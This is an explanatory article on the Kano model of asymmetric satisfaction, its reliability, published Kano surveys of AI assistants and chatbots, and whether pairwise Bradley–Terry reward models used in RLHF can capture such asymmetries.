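# Asymmetric user satisfaction and the limits of pairwise reward models

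## The Kano categories and how pairwise reward models work

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Research on product quality gives reason to ask whether these judgments capture everything that matters to users. Suppose a student asks an assistant to summarise the research on sleep and memory and to cite its sources. The student assumes the cited papers exist, so confirming this brings no special pleasure, but discovering that one doesn't exist may spoil the whole answer. The assistant may also mention, without being asked, that three of the papers draw on the same forty volunteers. The student would not have minded if the assistant had left this out, but may be glad to know it.

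Product researchers would call the real citations a must-be attribute, which people take for granted when it is present but which causes strong dissatisfaction when it fails. They would call the unasked-for remark an attractive attribute, or delighter, which pleases people when it is present but doesn't dissatisfy them when it is absent. A satisfaction asymmetry is a difference between how much satisfaction falls when an attribute fails and how much it rises when the attribute is delivered well. The student is an invented example, used only to illustrate these terms.

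### From job satisfaction to product quality

The idea began in the study of work. In a 1968 article, reprinted in Harvard Business Review's *Best of HBR* (2003), the psychologist Frederick Herzberg argued that one set of factors produces job satisfaction and a separate set produces dissatisfaction. He called achievement, recognition, responsibility, growth and the work itself "motivators". He used "hygiene factors" for things like company policy, supervision, salary and working conditions, which make people miserable when they are bad but only prevent that misery when they are good. On this view, the opposite of job dissatisfaction is the absence of dissatisfaction, which a person can reach without being satisfied.

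Herzberg drew on 12 investigations in which 1,685 employees, including nurses, accountants, food handlers and Hungarian engineers, described events at work that had left them extremely satisfied or extremely dissatisfied. Motivators made up 81% of the factors behind the satisfying events, and hygiene factors made up 69% of those behind the dissatisfying ones. The separation was strong but incomplete. Nearly a third of the factors behind dissatisfaction were motivators; one employee, for example, was unhappy at having done a job badly. Critics have also attributed the separation to the method, since people may credit themselves for good events and blame their surroundings for bad ones.

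Noriaki Kano, a Japanese researcher in quality management, became interested in Herzberg's work through quality circles, small groups of workers who look for ways to improve their own output. In *An Interview with Professor Noriaki Kano*, Turner describes how engineers from the American company Lockheed visited Japan in the early 1970s to study these circles. The circles did not work well in Lockheed's plants, and Kano travelled to the United States to find out why. He concluded that engineers ran the circles in Japan, while in America they were run by behavioural scientists and industrial psychologists, who concentrated on motivating the workers. This led him to study theories of motivation, and he began to wonder whether customers judge products the way the employees in Herzberg's research judged their jobs. His academic peers rejected the early research as too simple.

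A few years later, *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality* (Kano, Seraku and colleagues, 1984) published the theory. It proposed replacing the prevailing one-dimensional view of quality with a two-dimensional one that separates the objective state of a product from the customer's subjective response to it. The relation between the two can take a different form for each attribute, and attributes can be sorted into categories by that form. Kano and his co-authors tried the scheme in a consumer survey about television sets and table clocks, then used it to plan a new clock.

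### The five categories and their curves

*Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (Berger, Blauth and colleagues, 1993) explains the categories with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows how well a product performs in some respect, from failing to performing fully. The vertical axis runs from dissatisfied to satisfied, with a neutral point in the middle.

| Category | Shape of the satisfaction curve | Example from a car |
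|---|---|---|
| Must-be | Far below neutral when the attribute fails; rises to neutral and flattens out there | Brakes |
| One-dimensional | A straight line through neutral: better performance pleases, worse performance displeases | Fuel economy |
| Attractive | Flat at neutral when the attribute is absent; climbs steeply as it is delivered | A radio antenna that retracts by itself |
| Indifferent | Flat along neutral throughout | A cigarette lighter, for a buyer who has no use for one |
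| Reverse | A mirror image: satisfaction falls as more of the attribute is delivered | Extra gadgets, for a buyer who wants a basic car |

In a simplified numerical version of the Kano categories, let x be how well a product delivers an attribute, from −1 (complete failure) to 1 (full delivery), and let satisfaction be 0 when the customer is neutral. A one-dimensional attribute contributes c·x to satisfaction, where c is a positive number. A must-be attribute contributes c·x when x is below zero and nothing when x is above zero. An attractive attribute contributes nothing when x is below zero and c·x when x is above zero. An indifferent attribute always contributes nothing, and a reverse attribute contributes −c·x. Some attributes are a mix of these types, such as one that lowers satisfaction by three units when it fails and raises it by one when it succeeds. These mixed attributes also show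 a satisfaction asymmetry, though a weaker one than a pure must-be attribute.

Berger and colleagues describe the published curves as rough sketches, so it would be a mistake to read much precision into them. Fred Pouliot, a contributor to the same work, pointed out that the usual drawing does not quite match the questionnaire researchers use to assign the categories, which asks people how they would feel with and without a feature. His corrected version puts the flat half of both the must-be and attractive curves exactly on the neutral line.

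Quality managers concluded that once the brakes are good enough, improving them further adds less to satisfaction than working on fuel economy or an attractive feature. If the brakes are bad, fixing them adds more. For an assistant, response time might be a one-dimensional attribute and compliments on the user's question a reverse one, but these are guesses until someone asks users. An attribute's category also varies between people and over time. A feature that delights its first users can become something everyone expects once every competing product has it.

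The horizontal axis in Kano's scheme measures what the product objectively does, but many later studies use the customer's perception of performance instead. Mikulić and Prebežac (2011), in *A critical review of techniques for classifying quality attributes*, warn that the two are not equivalent. An attractive attribute in Kano's sense may turn out to be a dissatisfier when researchers measure perceived performance, and a must-be attribute may turn out to be a satisfier. With assistants, objective and perceived performance can differ widely. For example, a student who receives an invented citation and never looks it up perceives no failure, even though the assistant has objectively failed.

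### Four meanings of asymmetry

Writers on the subject use "asymmetry" to mean several things, four of which matter here. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The student's request can illustrate all four, with made-up numbers.

**A bent curve on one scale.** The student has a single level of satisfaction. An answer with real citations and no unasked-for remark leaves it at 0. An invented citation lowers it by 6 and the remark raises it by 2, so an answer with both leaves it at −4. A single scale is the most natural reading of Kano's diagram, which has one vertical axis.

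**Satisfaction and dissatisfaction as two scales.** On two scales, the same answer leaves the student with 6 units of annoyance and 2 units of pleasure, and the two do not merge. Another answer might cause 4 units of annoyance and no pleasure. Both answers would score −4 on a single scale, although the student experiences them differently. Herzberg held that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are separate in this way. Christopher Bolster, a contributor to the 1993 collection by Berger and colleagues, finds close parallels between Herzberg's theory and Kano's. Motivators correspond to attractive attributes, and hygiene factors to must-be attributes. One-dimensional attributes have no clear counterpart in Herzberg, because they move a person along what looks like one continuous line from displeasure to pleasure. Bolster nevertheless holds that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are not simple opposites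 in Kano's theory either, so researchers have never fully settled which picture the categories assume. Because a single satisfaction rating cannot distinguish the two pictures, a researcher has to ask about pleasure and annoyance separately and see whether they vary independently.

**Loss aversion** is the idea that people may weigh a loss from a reference point more heavily than a gain of the same size. It comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, uses the theory's value curve to illustrate that people value the same outcome differently depending on where they start. If the student is used to summaries of four papers, a summary of three might lower satisfaction by 2 units and a summary of five might raise it by 1. Loss aversion differs from Kano's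 scheme in that a gain still raises satisfaction, whereas better performance on a must-be attribute does not. It can also affect every attribute in the same way, whereas Kano's categories exist because attributes differ. The reference point moves, so a student who has received an unasked-for insight every day for a month may come to feel its absence as a loss, and the attribute would then have changed category in Kano's terms.

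**Non-compensatory choice** follows a rule under which no amount of one attribute makes up for failure on another. A steep satisfaction curve does not imply such a rule. If an invented citation lowers satisfaction by 6 units and each insight raises it by 2, four insights more than make up for the citation, but a student who follows a non-compensatory rule would still reject the answer. The rule does not require strong feelings. An editor may calmly reject any manuscript with a false reference as a matter of policy. Such a rule can take the form of an acceptability threshold, the level of quality below which a person would reject an answer whatever the alternative is.

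### How comparisons become a reward model

Training on human judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps. Developers first train a reward model on pairwise preferences from many paid workers, so that it can rate any piece of text. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher ratings. Developers use preferences mainly where no program can check an answer, as with the tone of a letter or the clarity of an explanation.

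Each item of training data comes from a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many interfaces also let the person grade how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie, though other interfaces allow one. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces the judgment to a chosen answer and a rejected answer. This discards the person's rating of how much better the chosen answer was.

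To turn such records into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with a "playing strength" for each competitor, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who gave it its standard form in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

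The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half. In sport, each player has a score, but an assistant can give too many different answers to score each one separately. The reward model is therefore a neural network that computes a score from the prompt and answer, which lets it score answers that no person has compared.

Suppose the reward model currently scores two answers to the student. Answer A, which has only real citations and no extra remark, scores 2.0. Answer B, which has the remark and one invented citation, scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A in about 82% of comparisons. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula.

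Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. For each comparison it computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and changes the network slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. The pressure on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. A choice of A therefore widens the gap with a force of 0.18, and a choice of B narrows it with a force of 0.82. When 82 people out of 100 choose A, the two pressures cancel, and the gap stays at about 1.5. Had 95 chosen A, it would have grown to about 2.9.

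### How the scores shape the assistant

In the second step, the assistant writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Lambert gives a formula for the ideal result, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the assistant used to write A and B equally often, ideal training with β at 1 would make A about 4.5 times as likely as B. Lowering β to 0.5 would weaken the penalty and raise the ratio to about 20 to 1.

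So the size of the gap between two answers' scores matters as well as its direction. If the reward model scores an answer with an invented citation only slightly below one without, training will only weakly discourage invented citations. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, applies the same kind of loss to the assistant's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward model, but it learns from the same chosen and rejected answers.

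A reward model's single score has to reflect many factors. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the judgment. He also points out that developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will choose, but then use it for a different aim, producing a good assistant.

Kano's categories suggest one way this could go wrong. A person may reject one answer because it contains an invented citation, and another because it lacks a pleasant extra. The training data record both comparisons as one answer chosen and one rejected, even though the person found the first rejected answer useless and the second perfectly good. However, people may agree far more often about the invented citation than about the missing extra, and the formula turns stronger agreement into a larger gap, so the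 reward model might recover some of the difference.

We therefore need to answer two questions separately. The first is whether people's satisfaction with AI assistants has the asymmetry Kano described, where some attributes mainly reduce satisfaction when they fail and others mainly increase it when they are present. The second is whether reward models that learn from choices between two answers lose this asymmetry, if it exists.

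## What Kano surveys of AI assistants report

Several research groups have given Kano's questionnaire to people who use AI products, including ChatGPT, AI tools for academic research, and chatbots for customer service, travel and alcohol treatment. Most of the groups found both must-be and attractive attributes, but they agreed much less about which attributes belong in each category. They asked mainly about what a product can do, and hardly ever about how good a particular answer is.

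### How the questionnaire works

For each feature, respondents to a Kano questionnaire answer two questions about how they would feel if the product had it and how they would feel if it didn't. *Rapid computation and visualization of data from Kano surveys in R* (Atlason and Giacalone, 2018) lists the same five possible answers for both questions: respondents can like it, regard it as a must, feel neutral, be able to live with it, or dislike it. An evaluation table assigns a category to each of the 25 combinations of answers.

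| If present ↓ / if absent → | Like | Must be | Neutral | Live with | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like** | Questionable | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive | One-dimensional |
| **Must be** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Neutral** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Live with** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
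| **Dislike** | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

A feature is must-be for a person who would dislike its absence but wouldn't especially like its presence. Nine combinations of answers count as indifferent, including some that look like a mild must-be. For example, someone may say a chatbot must remember earlier messages but they could live with one that forgets them. "Questionable" marks contradictory answers, such as liking both the presence and the absence of a feature.

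The simplest way to classify a feature is to find the category that fits the largest number of respondents. This ignores everyone else's answers, so most researchers also calculate the Better and Worse coefficients. If A, O, M and I are the numbers of people for whom the feature is attractive, one-dimensional, must-be and indifferent, then

Better = (A + O) / (A + O + M + I)

Worse = −(O + M) / (A + O + M + I).

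The Better score is the share of people who would like having the feature. The Worse score is the share who would dislike not having it, written as a negative number. Both scores exclude reverse and questionable answers.

Car and Šimunić (2025), in *Customer preferences towards AI functionalities in OTAs*, publish the counts behind their coefficients. They asked 228 customers of online travel agencies, such as Booking.com, about 12 AI features. One of these, a 24-hour support chatbot, was must-be for 71 people, one-dimensional for 39, attractive for 28 and indifferent for 71. Better is 67/209, or 0.32, and Worse is −110/209, or −0.53. The calculation leaves out five people who gave contradictory answers and 14 who would rather have no chatbot, although adding one would make those 14 less satisfied.

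The Better and Worse coefficients show how many people react to a feature, not how strongly they feel. Someone who would be mildly irritated by its absence and someone who would be furious can both answer "I dislike it that way". If Worse is larger in size than Better, more people would dislike the feature's absence than would like its presence. This is weaker evidence of a satisfaction asymmetry than a direct measurement of how far satisfaction falls without the feature and rises with it.

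The two questions also don't measure how people feel about partial success. Atlason and Giacalone draw a satisfaction curve for each feature, but only its two ends come from people's answers. They assume the shape in between, using a straight line for one-dimensional features and an exponential curve for must-be and attractive ones.

### A survey of 412 researchers in China

Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond writing machines*, report the most detailed results on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, together with specialised AI tools for academic work. In May 2025 they interviewed 45 researchers at Chinese universities about what they wanted from these tools. They used software to group the interview sentences by topic, checked the groups by hand, and arrived at 15 functions. In June they distributed 500 questionnaires and kept 412, excluding incomplete ones and any that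 took less than five minutes. The respondents closely matched China's research workforce in field and academic rank.

Kong and colleagues do not publish the number of people in each category, but the coefficients limit what it could be. The last column below gives the smallest share of usable answers that could belong to that row's category.

| Function | Better | Worse | Category | Smallest possible share |
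|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 0.08 | −0.91 | Must-be | 83% |
| Citation and reference management | 0.12 | −0.83 | Must-be | 71% |
| Plagiarism and ethics check | 0.15 | −0.79 | Must-be | 64% |
| Manuscript drafting and polishing | 0.69 | −0.61 | One-dimensional | 30% |
| Finding gaps in the literature | 0.65 | −0.64 | One-dimensional | 29% |
| Summarising literature by theme | 0.71 | −0.53 | One-dimensional | 24% |
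| Tracking research impact | 0.61 | −0.62 | One-dimensional | 23% |
| Summaries for the public | 0.68 | −0.55 | One-dimensional | 23% |
| Automated data preprocessing | 0.63 | −0.57 | One-dimensional | 20% |
| Outlining research proposals | 0.59 | −0.58 | One-dimensional | 17% |
| Promoting published research | 0.82 | −0.09 | Attractive | 73% |
| Recommending journals | 0.81 | −0.15 | Attractive | 66% |
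| Brainstorming new hypotheses | 0.78 | −0.12 | Attractive | 66% |
| Finding key literature | 0.72 | −0.19 | Attractive | 53% |
| Explaining statistical results | 0.71 | −0.22 | Attractive | 49% |

Data privacy is nearly a textbook must-be attribute. Some 91% of usable answers express dislike of a tool without it, and only 8% express liking for a tool that has it. The 91% are all either must-be or one-dimensional answers. One-dimensional answers also express liking for a tool that has the feature, so they make up at most 8% of the total, which leaves at least 83% for must-be. For hypothesis brainstorming, 78% of usable answers express liking for a tool that has it and 12% express dislike of a tool without it, so at least 66% classify it as attractive.

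The coefficients are much less informative about the seven one-dimensional functions. For example, 59% would like to have the function that outlines research proposals, and 58% would dislike its absence. The function is one-dimensional for people in both groups, who could make up anywhere from 17% to 58% of the total. If they make up 17%, the function is attractive for 42% and must-be for 41%. A function can therefore be labelled one-dimensional because people disagree about it, even if few of them individually regard it that way. Kong and colleagues asked only about presence and absence, so their data cannot establish the clear linear relationship with satisfaction that they report for these functions.

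Kong and colleagues call one attribute "citation accuracy" in their abstract, but their definition covers formatting references in a journal's style and checking details such as dates and page numbers. Their sample question is about automatic formatting. The high Worse coefficient therefore shows that researchers expect help with references, but not how they would react if an assistant cited a paper that doesn't exist. They would probably mind that at least as much.

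### Errors in the researchers' survey

The paper contains several inconsistencies. It classifies all 15 functions as must-be (three), one-dimensional (seven) or attractive (five), but then mentions three indifferent functions. It gives game-like features and a customisable interface as examples of these, but neither is among the 15.

Kong and colleagues also compare importance scores between groups of researchers. They derive the scores from the Better and Worse coefficients and report a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, for each group. But each coefficient describes a whole group, so individuals have no coefficients that could vary. The standard deviations also don't seem to come from scoring each person 1 if a function would please them and 0 if it wouldn't. For scientists and engineers rating data preprocessing, the paper gives an average of 0.75 and a standard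 deviation of 0.21, but that scoring would produce a standard deviation of about 0.43.

Another problem is that the average scores for hypothesis brainstorming are 0.71 for the 220 respondents in science and engineering and 0.77 for the 154 in the humanities and social sciences, yet the Better coefficient for the full sample is 0.78. If the scores were Better coefficients, the remaining 38 respondents would need an average above 1, which is impossible. Kong and colleagues must have used some other score, and they do not say what it was.

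These errors make the group comparisons hard to trust and lower confidence in the main table too. An outside researcher would need the individual answers, or at least the number of answers in each category, to check the classification, but the supplementary data contains only the coefficients, the categories and group summaries.

### Less agreement among travellers and patients

Car and Šimunić found much less agreement among travellers. Voice search had the highest must-be share of their 12 features, at 42% of usable answers. 78 people expected it (must-be), 74 did not care about it (indifferent) and 31 would rather not have it (reverse). Car and Šimunić nonetheless conclude that customers expect voice search. The travel chatbot was must-be for as many people as were indifferent to it. Car and Šimunić break such ties in favour of must-be, and their two other scoring methods also put the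 chatbot in that category.

A feature's category can also depend on the scoring method. Car and Šimunić classified each of the 12 features by its most common category, by its coefficients, and by converting the answers to numbers and averaging them. The three methods agreed on only six features. Price forecasting was indifferent by the most common category, must-be by the coefficients, and one-dimensional by the averages. Car and Šimunić settled on one-dimensional.

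For *Understanding the Functional Needs of Patients With Cardiovascular Disease Regarding Nursing Robots*, Wu and Kang (2026) surveyed 156 heart patients at a hospital in Wuhan. Nursing robots are very different from chatbots, but some of their functions, such as answering medical questions, are similar. Two ways of classifying the answers gave different results for keeping patients company, which was indifferent by its most common category but must-be by its coefficients. Wu and Kang classed coefficients as high or low by comparing them with the average for all 15 functions, so a function's category depends partly on which other functions were in the survey. The clearest must-be function was monitoring patients and warning of problems, which 43% of usable answers placed in that category. Chapman and Callegaro (2022) found that Kano categories may be unreliable with fewer than 200 people,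 and this sample was smaller than that.

The strongest must-be features in these two surveys reached 42% and 43%, while data privacy reached at least 83% among the Chinese researchers. Part of the gap may be real, since neither Car and Šimunić nor Wu and Kang asked about privacy, and people may agree more about privacy than about voice search. Kong and colleagues also took their functions from interviews about what researchers wanted, so respondents were less likely to be indifferent to them. Even so, their results are unusually clear-cut. None of their 15 functions has a Better coefficient between 0.15 and 0.59, whereas all 12 travel features fall in that range.

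### ChatGPT and other chatbots

Young, Lee and Hong (2024), in *User satisfaction with the service quality of ChatGPT*, surveyed 200 people and found must-be, one-dimensional and attractive attributes. They report that improving the attractive attributes strongly influenced satisfaction, while improving the must-be ones had only a weak influence. Kano's theory predicts this result, but the result is not an independent test of the theory if influence was measured with the Better coefficient. Must-be answers add nothing to the numerator of that coefficient, so a feature with many of them will tend to score low.

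The survey may also be out of date. A master's thesis from Sogang University in South Korea, *User Satisfaction Research on the Service Quality of ChatGPT* (2023), covers the same subject with the same type of coefficient. If the article uses the thesis's data, the respondents judged ChatGPT less than a year after its release, when many things users now expect were still new.

Before ChatGPT existed, Yang (2022) sorted 14 factors in people's preferences for chatbot services into Kano categories in *A Study on the Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction in AI Chatbot*, and classified interactivity as must-be. Yang also found that dissatisfied users tended to leave the service without complaining. If users of current assistants do the same, a company that relies on complaints will underestimate the damage its failures do.

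In *Using the Kano Method to Evaluate Features of Chatbot-Based Technological Support*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked patients and their companions about a chatbot for people recovering from alcohol use disorder. Patients cared most about managing their own recovery, while companions put communication and emotional support first. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, which designers need to know about. Patients were also keen to adjust the chatbot's personality to suit their mood.

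### Which must-be attributes recur

Privacy has the strongest evidence of being a recurring must-be attribute. It had the highest must-be share among the researchers Kong and colleagues surveyed, and it was also must-be for the intensive-care nurses in *Analysis of ICU Nurses' Needs for Intelligent Excreta Nursing Robots*, who judged robots that clean patients. These are only two surveys of very different products, and the others add little evidence because most of the published feature lists do not include privacy.

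Outside privacy, similar functions often land in different categories:

- **Recommendations.** Journal recommendations are attractive to researchers. Personalised travel suggestions are must-be, but only by 76 people to 74 who are indifferent.
- **Summaries.** Literature summaries are one-dimensional for researchers. Half of the travellers were indifferent to an automatic summary of their accommodation and nearby attractions.
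- **Warnings.** Heart patients treat monitoring and warnings as must-be. Warnings about risks at a destination are attractive to travellers by two of Car and Šimunić's three methods, and one-dimensional by the other.

Some of this variation is to be expected, since a heart patient may depend on a warning about an abnormal pulse, while a traveller can look up the local risks. But these surveys can't show whether a good summary, for example, is a must-be feature for users of assistants in general, because that depends on who is asking for the summary and what they need it for.

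### Features of a product and qualities of an answer

The larger problem in applying these surveys to reward models is that a reward model scores the text of a single answer. Data privacy is the clearest must-be attribute in any of the surveys, but it is usually not a property of the text. Two answers from the same assistant normally come with the same privacy protection, so a person choosing between them cannot express a preference about privacy. Other survey items concern whether a tool offers a function. If a researcher asks an assistant to recommend a journal, both candidate answers will probably recommend one, and the choice will depend on which recommendation is better.

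Kano questionnaires usually cover the absence of a feature but not its failure. A researcher whose assistant cannot format references has to format them by hand. If the assistant formats them wrongly, the researcher may not notice until a journal editor does, which could easily be worse. The distinction matters even more for facts, because inventing a citation does a very different kind of harm from giving none.

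Kong and colleagues advise universities to treat data privacy and citation integrity as "veto criteria" when buying AI tools. A veto is non-compensatory, meaning that no amount of good brainstorming makes up for bad privacy. The advice may be sensible, but the survey did not test whether researchers would reject a tool that was good at brainstorming and bad on privacy, because respondents judged each function separately and never had to weigh one against another. Kong and colleagues do acknowledge that people's stated preferences may differ from what they do in practice.

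Two studies come somewhat closer to assessing the quality of answers. Deutschländer, Weigand and colleagues applied the Kano model to aspects of the user experience of voice assistants and compared age groups. These aspects are qualities rather than functions, but they still describe the assistant as a whole.

Schroeder (2025), in *User Experience, Kano-Modell und Chatbots*, observed 12 people as they chatted with a company chatbot simulated by ChatGPT-4o. Schroeder recorded their facial expressions, gestures, posture and tone of voice, then interviewed them briefly. Personalised suggestions were an important source of delight, whereas Car and Šimunić had classed them as must-be. Schroeder's participants had the advantage of reacting to actual replies rather than imagined features. However, Schroeder sorted the requirements into basic, performance and delight factors without Kano's paired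 questions, and presents the result as something for a larger quantitative study to check.

A Kano survey about answers would need to ask about properties that can differ between two replies to the same prompt, such as whether every cited paper exists or whether the reply points out a flaw the user missed. Respondents could read one reply with the property and one without it, then say how they felt about each. None of the surveys of AI products described here did this.

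## How reliable the Kano questionnaire is

The surveys of AI products that used Kano's paired questions assume that people can tell the five answers apart and would answer the same way a second time. The largest test of those assumptions is *Kano Analysis* (2022), in which two Google researchers, Chapman and Callegaro, put Kano questions about smartphones to 10,638 people using seven versions of an online survey. They chose a touch screen as a likely must-be feature, a higher-resolution camera as a one-dimensional one, and cable-free charging from light and movement as an attractive one.

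Chapman and Callegaro conclude that the method produces a persuasive story that nobody can check. Their data support some parts of this criticism better than others.

### Asking the same question twice

In one version, 1,501 people answered the same question about cable-free charging twice, a few seconds apart. Only 39% of those who first chose "I expect it" chose it again, and about 40% switched to "I like it". People repeated the other answers more consistently. The counts below are calculated from Chapman and Callegaro's published percentages.

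| First answer | People | Same answer again | Most common change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like it | 1,045 | 91% | 47 people, to "I feel neutral" |
| I dislike it | 40 | 78% | 4 people, to "I like it" |
| I feel neutral | 274 | 75% | 42 people, to "I like it" |
| I can tolerate it | 68 | 54% | 14 people, to "I feel neutral" |
| I expect it | 74 | 39% | 30 people, to "I like it" |

Overall, 83% of people repeated their answer, but about 52% would have matched by chance because "I like it" was so popular. Chapman and Callegaro say that people agreed with themselves only 61% of the time, but that figure is an index that corrects for chance, not the share of people who gave the same answer. When they turned the answers into numbers, the correlation between the first and second rounds was 0.735. By the usual standard for survey questions, 0.8 is good and anything below 0.7 is poor.

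The result for "I expect it" is the most damaging, but it comes from 74 people, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 50%. A phone that charges itself from light and movement is also an odd thing to expect. Some of the 74 may have read the question carelessly, or meant that phones will probably work this way one day. People who say they expect a touch screen have a much better reason to expect it, and may well answer more consistently. Chapman and Callegaro could not check this because they retested only one feature.

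### Why the switch matters

Switching from "I expect it" to "I like it" changes a feature's category in Kano's evaluation table. The feature moves from must-be to one-dimensional if the person would dislike going without it, and from indifferent to attractive if they would be neutral about its absence or could tolerate it.

The touch screen shows how much this could matter. It was must-be for 60% of people and one-dimensional for 19%. If 40% of the first group switched to "I like it", the shares would become 36% and 43%, and the touch screen would count as one-dimensional, even though it is about as basic as smartphone features get. Its Better coefficient would rise from 0.26 to 0.51. Its Worse coefficient would stay at −0.83, because nobody's answer about doing without a touch screen would have changed.

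A Kano survey can still show that people would dislike losing a feature, but this kind of confusion makes it less able to show that they take the feature for granted when they have it. That is the only difference between a must-be attribute and a one-dimensional one.

### Rewording the answers

*Wordings of the Kano Model's Questionnaire* (Song and Park, 2012) reports the same confusion in Korea, where the usual answer options are a literal translation from the Japanese. In a pilot, many people who took a feature for granted said afterwards that they had ticked the answer for liking it. Song and Park then had 120 students judge 30 smartphone attributes with the questionnaire. None of the attributes came out as must-be, and 21 came out as one-dimensional. Even reliable calls were one-dimensional for 61% of the students and must-be for only 29%. Song and Park also taught the Kano categories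 to 49 other students and asked them to sort the attributes directly, and 92% of this group classified reliable calls as must-be.

Song and Park rewrote the answers to sound more like everyday speech. "It is a matter of course" became something like "of course it should be that way", and "it can't be helped" became "I don't like it, but it can't be helped". When 168 students used the new wording, six attributes qualified as must-be, including reliable calls, battery safety and security. The questionnaire now matched the direct sorting on 87% of attributes, up from 60%. The new answers clearly convey Kano's definitions better. But the students who did the direct sorting had just learned those definitions, so the test doesn't show that either wording predicts how satisfied people are with their phones.

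In *Going beyond the binary*, Jago goes further and drops the two most confusing answers. Respondents say whether they would be happy, neutral or unhappy, and the neutral option adds "I wouldn't think about it". Jago, who works for the research company that developed this version, notes that Kano himself suggested three answers in 2001. The shorter list should be easier to use, but Jago reports no repeat test. Someone who takes a touch screen for granted could also still say they would be happy to have one.

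The wording of the questions also matters. The market researcher Terry Grapentine describes a test in which Mikulić and Prebežac asked about mobile banking in two ways. When they asked how customers would feel if a bank did or did not provide it, 59% of the answers put it in the "attractive" category. When they asked about a service that worked very well or very poorly, 22% did. The difference doesn't mean the answers were careless, since a customer can be content without mobile banking and still be angry when it loses a payment. The assistant surveys mostly used the first kind of question.

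### One scale or several feelings

Chapman and Callegaro also object that the five answers overlap. A person can like, expect and be able to tolerate the same feature. Many researchers nevertheless treat the answers as points on a single scale. One popular online guide scores answers to the question about having a feature from 4 for "like" to −2 for "dislike", with 2 for "must be" and 0 for "neutral". Car and Šimunić used three methods to classify travel features, one of which was to convert the answers to numbers and average them.

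To test whether the answers lie on a line, Chapman and Callegaro let respondents to two versions of the survey tick as many answers as they wanted. If the answers do lie on a line, people who tick "I like it" should be more likely to tick its neighbour, "I expect it". They were less likely to. The same was true of "I dislike it" and "I can tolerate it". In all, 9 of 13 predictions about the correlations between answers held, but only 2 of the 5 that didn't involve "I dislike it" did.

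Chapman and Callegaro then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain why certain answers go together. A single factor explained 26% of the variation and was almost identical to the "I dislike it" answer. Two factors explained 52%. One was essentially liking and the other disliking, and they were only weakly correlated (0.27). The three middle answers did not fit either factor well.

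This is a good reason not to average the answers. It is weaker evidence against the categories, which treat the answers as different in kind and don't require them to fall on a single scale. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because people who tick only one box when several are allowed make every pair of answers look opposed. Chapman and Callegaro acknowledge that such habits may have affected the factor analysis. Two loosely related factors for liking and disliking are also roughly what we would expect if, as Herzberg argued, satisfaction and dissatisfaction are separate.

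Samoylov (2022), in *Criticisms and counter-criticisms of Kano model*, replies that the mixture is deliberate. Samoylov directs Conjointly, a company that sells Kano surveys. Samoylov argues that respondents pick whichever feeling is strongest, and that a researcher needs different kinds of feeling to tell a must-be feature from an attractive one. This is a fair account of the design, but it is less reassuring because 30 of 74 people changed their strongest feeling within seconds.

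### What a single label hides

Five versions of the survey used the ordinary format, with one answer per question, and 7,624 people completed them. The published shares are enough to calculate the Better and Worse coefficients.

| Feature | Attractive | One-dimensional | Must-be | Indifferent | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch screen | 5% | 19% | 60% | 11% | 0.26 | −0.83 |
| Higher-resolution camera | 31% | 23% | 16% | 24% | 0.57 | −0.41 |
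| Cable-free charging | 57% | 9% | 2% | 22% | 0.73 | −0.12 |

Two of the three features fell into the categories Chapman and Callegaro expected, but the camera did not. Its most common category was attractive in all five samples of about 1,500 people each, yet 67% to 72% of respondents in every sample fell into some other category. The labels alone would make the camera and cable-free charging look alike. Their coefficients differ greatly, since 41% of usable answers express dislike of a phone without the better camera, compared with only 12% for one without cable-free charging.

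The prediction about the camera may have been wrong, rather than the questionnaire. The question described a camera better than the current one, so buyers who don't get it keep the quality they are used to, and many would not mind. Chapman and Callegaro suspect a deeper problem, which is that people who buy technology expect every new model to be better and may see the improvement as both attractive and a must. Samoylov partly agrees, calling one-dimensional features a weak spot in the theory and suggesting that companies treat them as both attractive and must-be.

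All five large samples gave the camera the same label, which counts in the method's favour, but the shares varied more. The must-be share ranged from 11% to 21%, far more than chance would produce in samples this big. The Worse coefficient ranged from −0.36 to −0.46, while Better stayed between 0.54 and 0.61, so a gap of a few hundredths between two published coefficients means very little. The versions differed in details such as question order, which may explain the variation.

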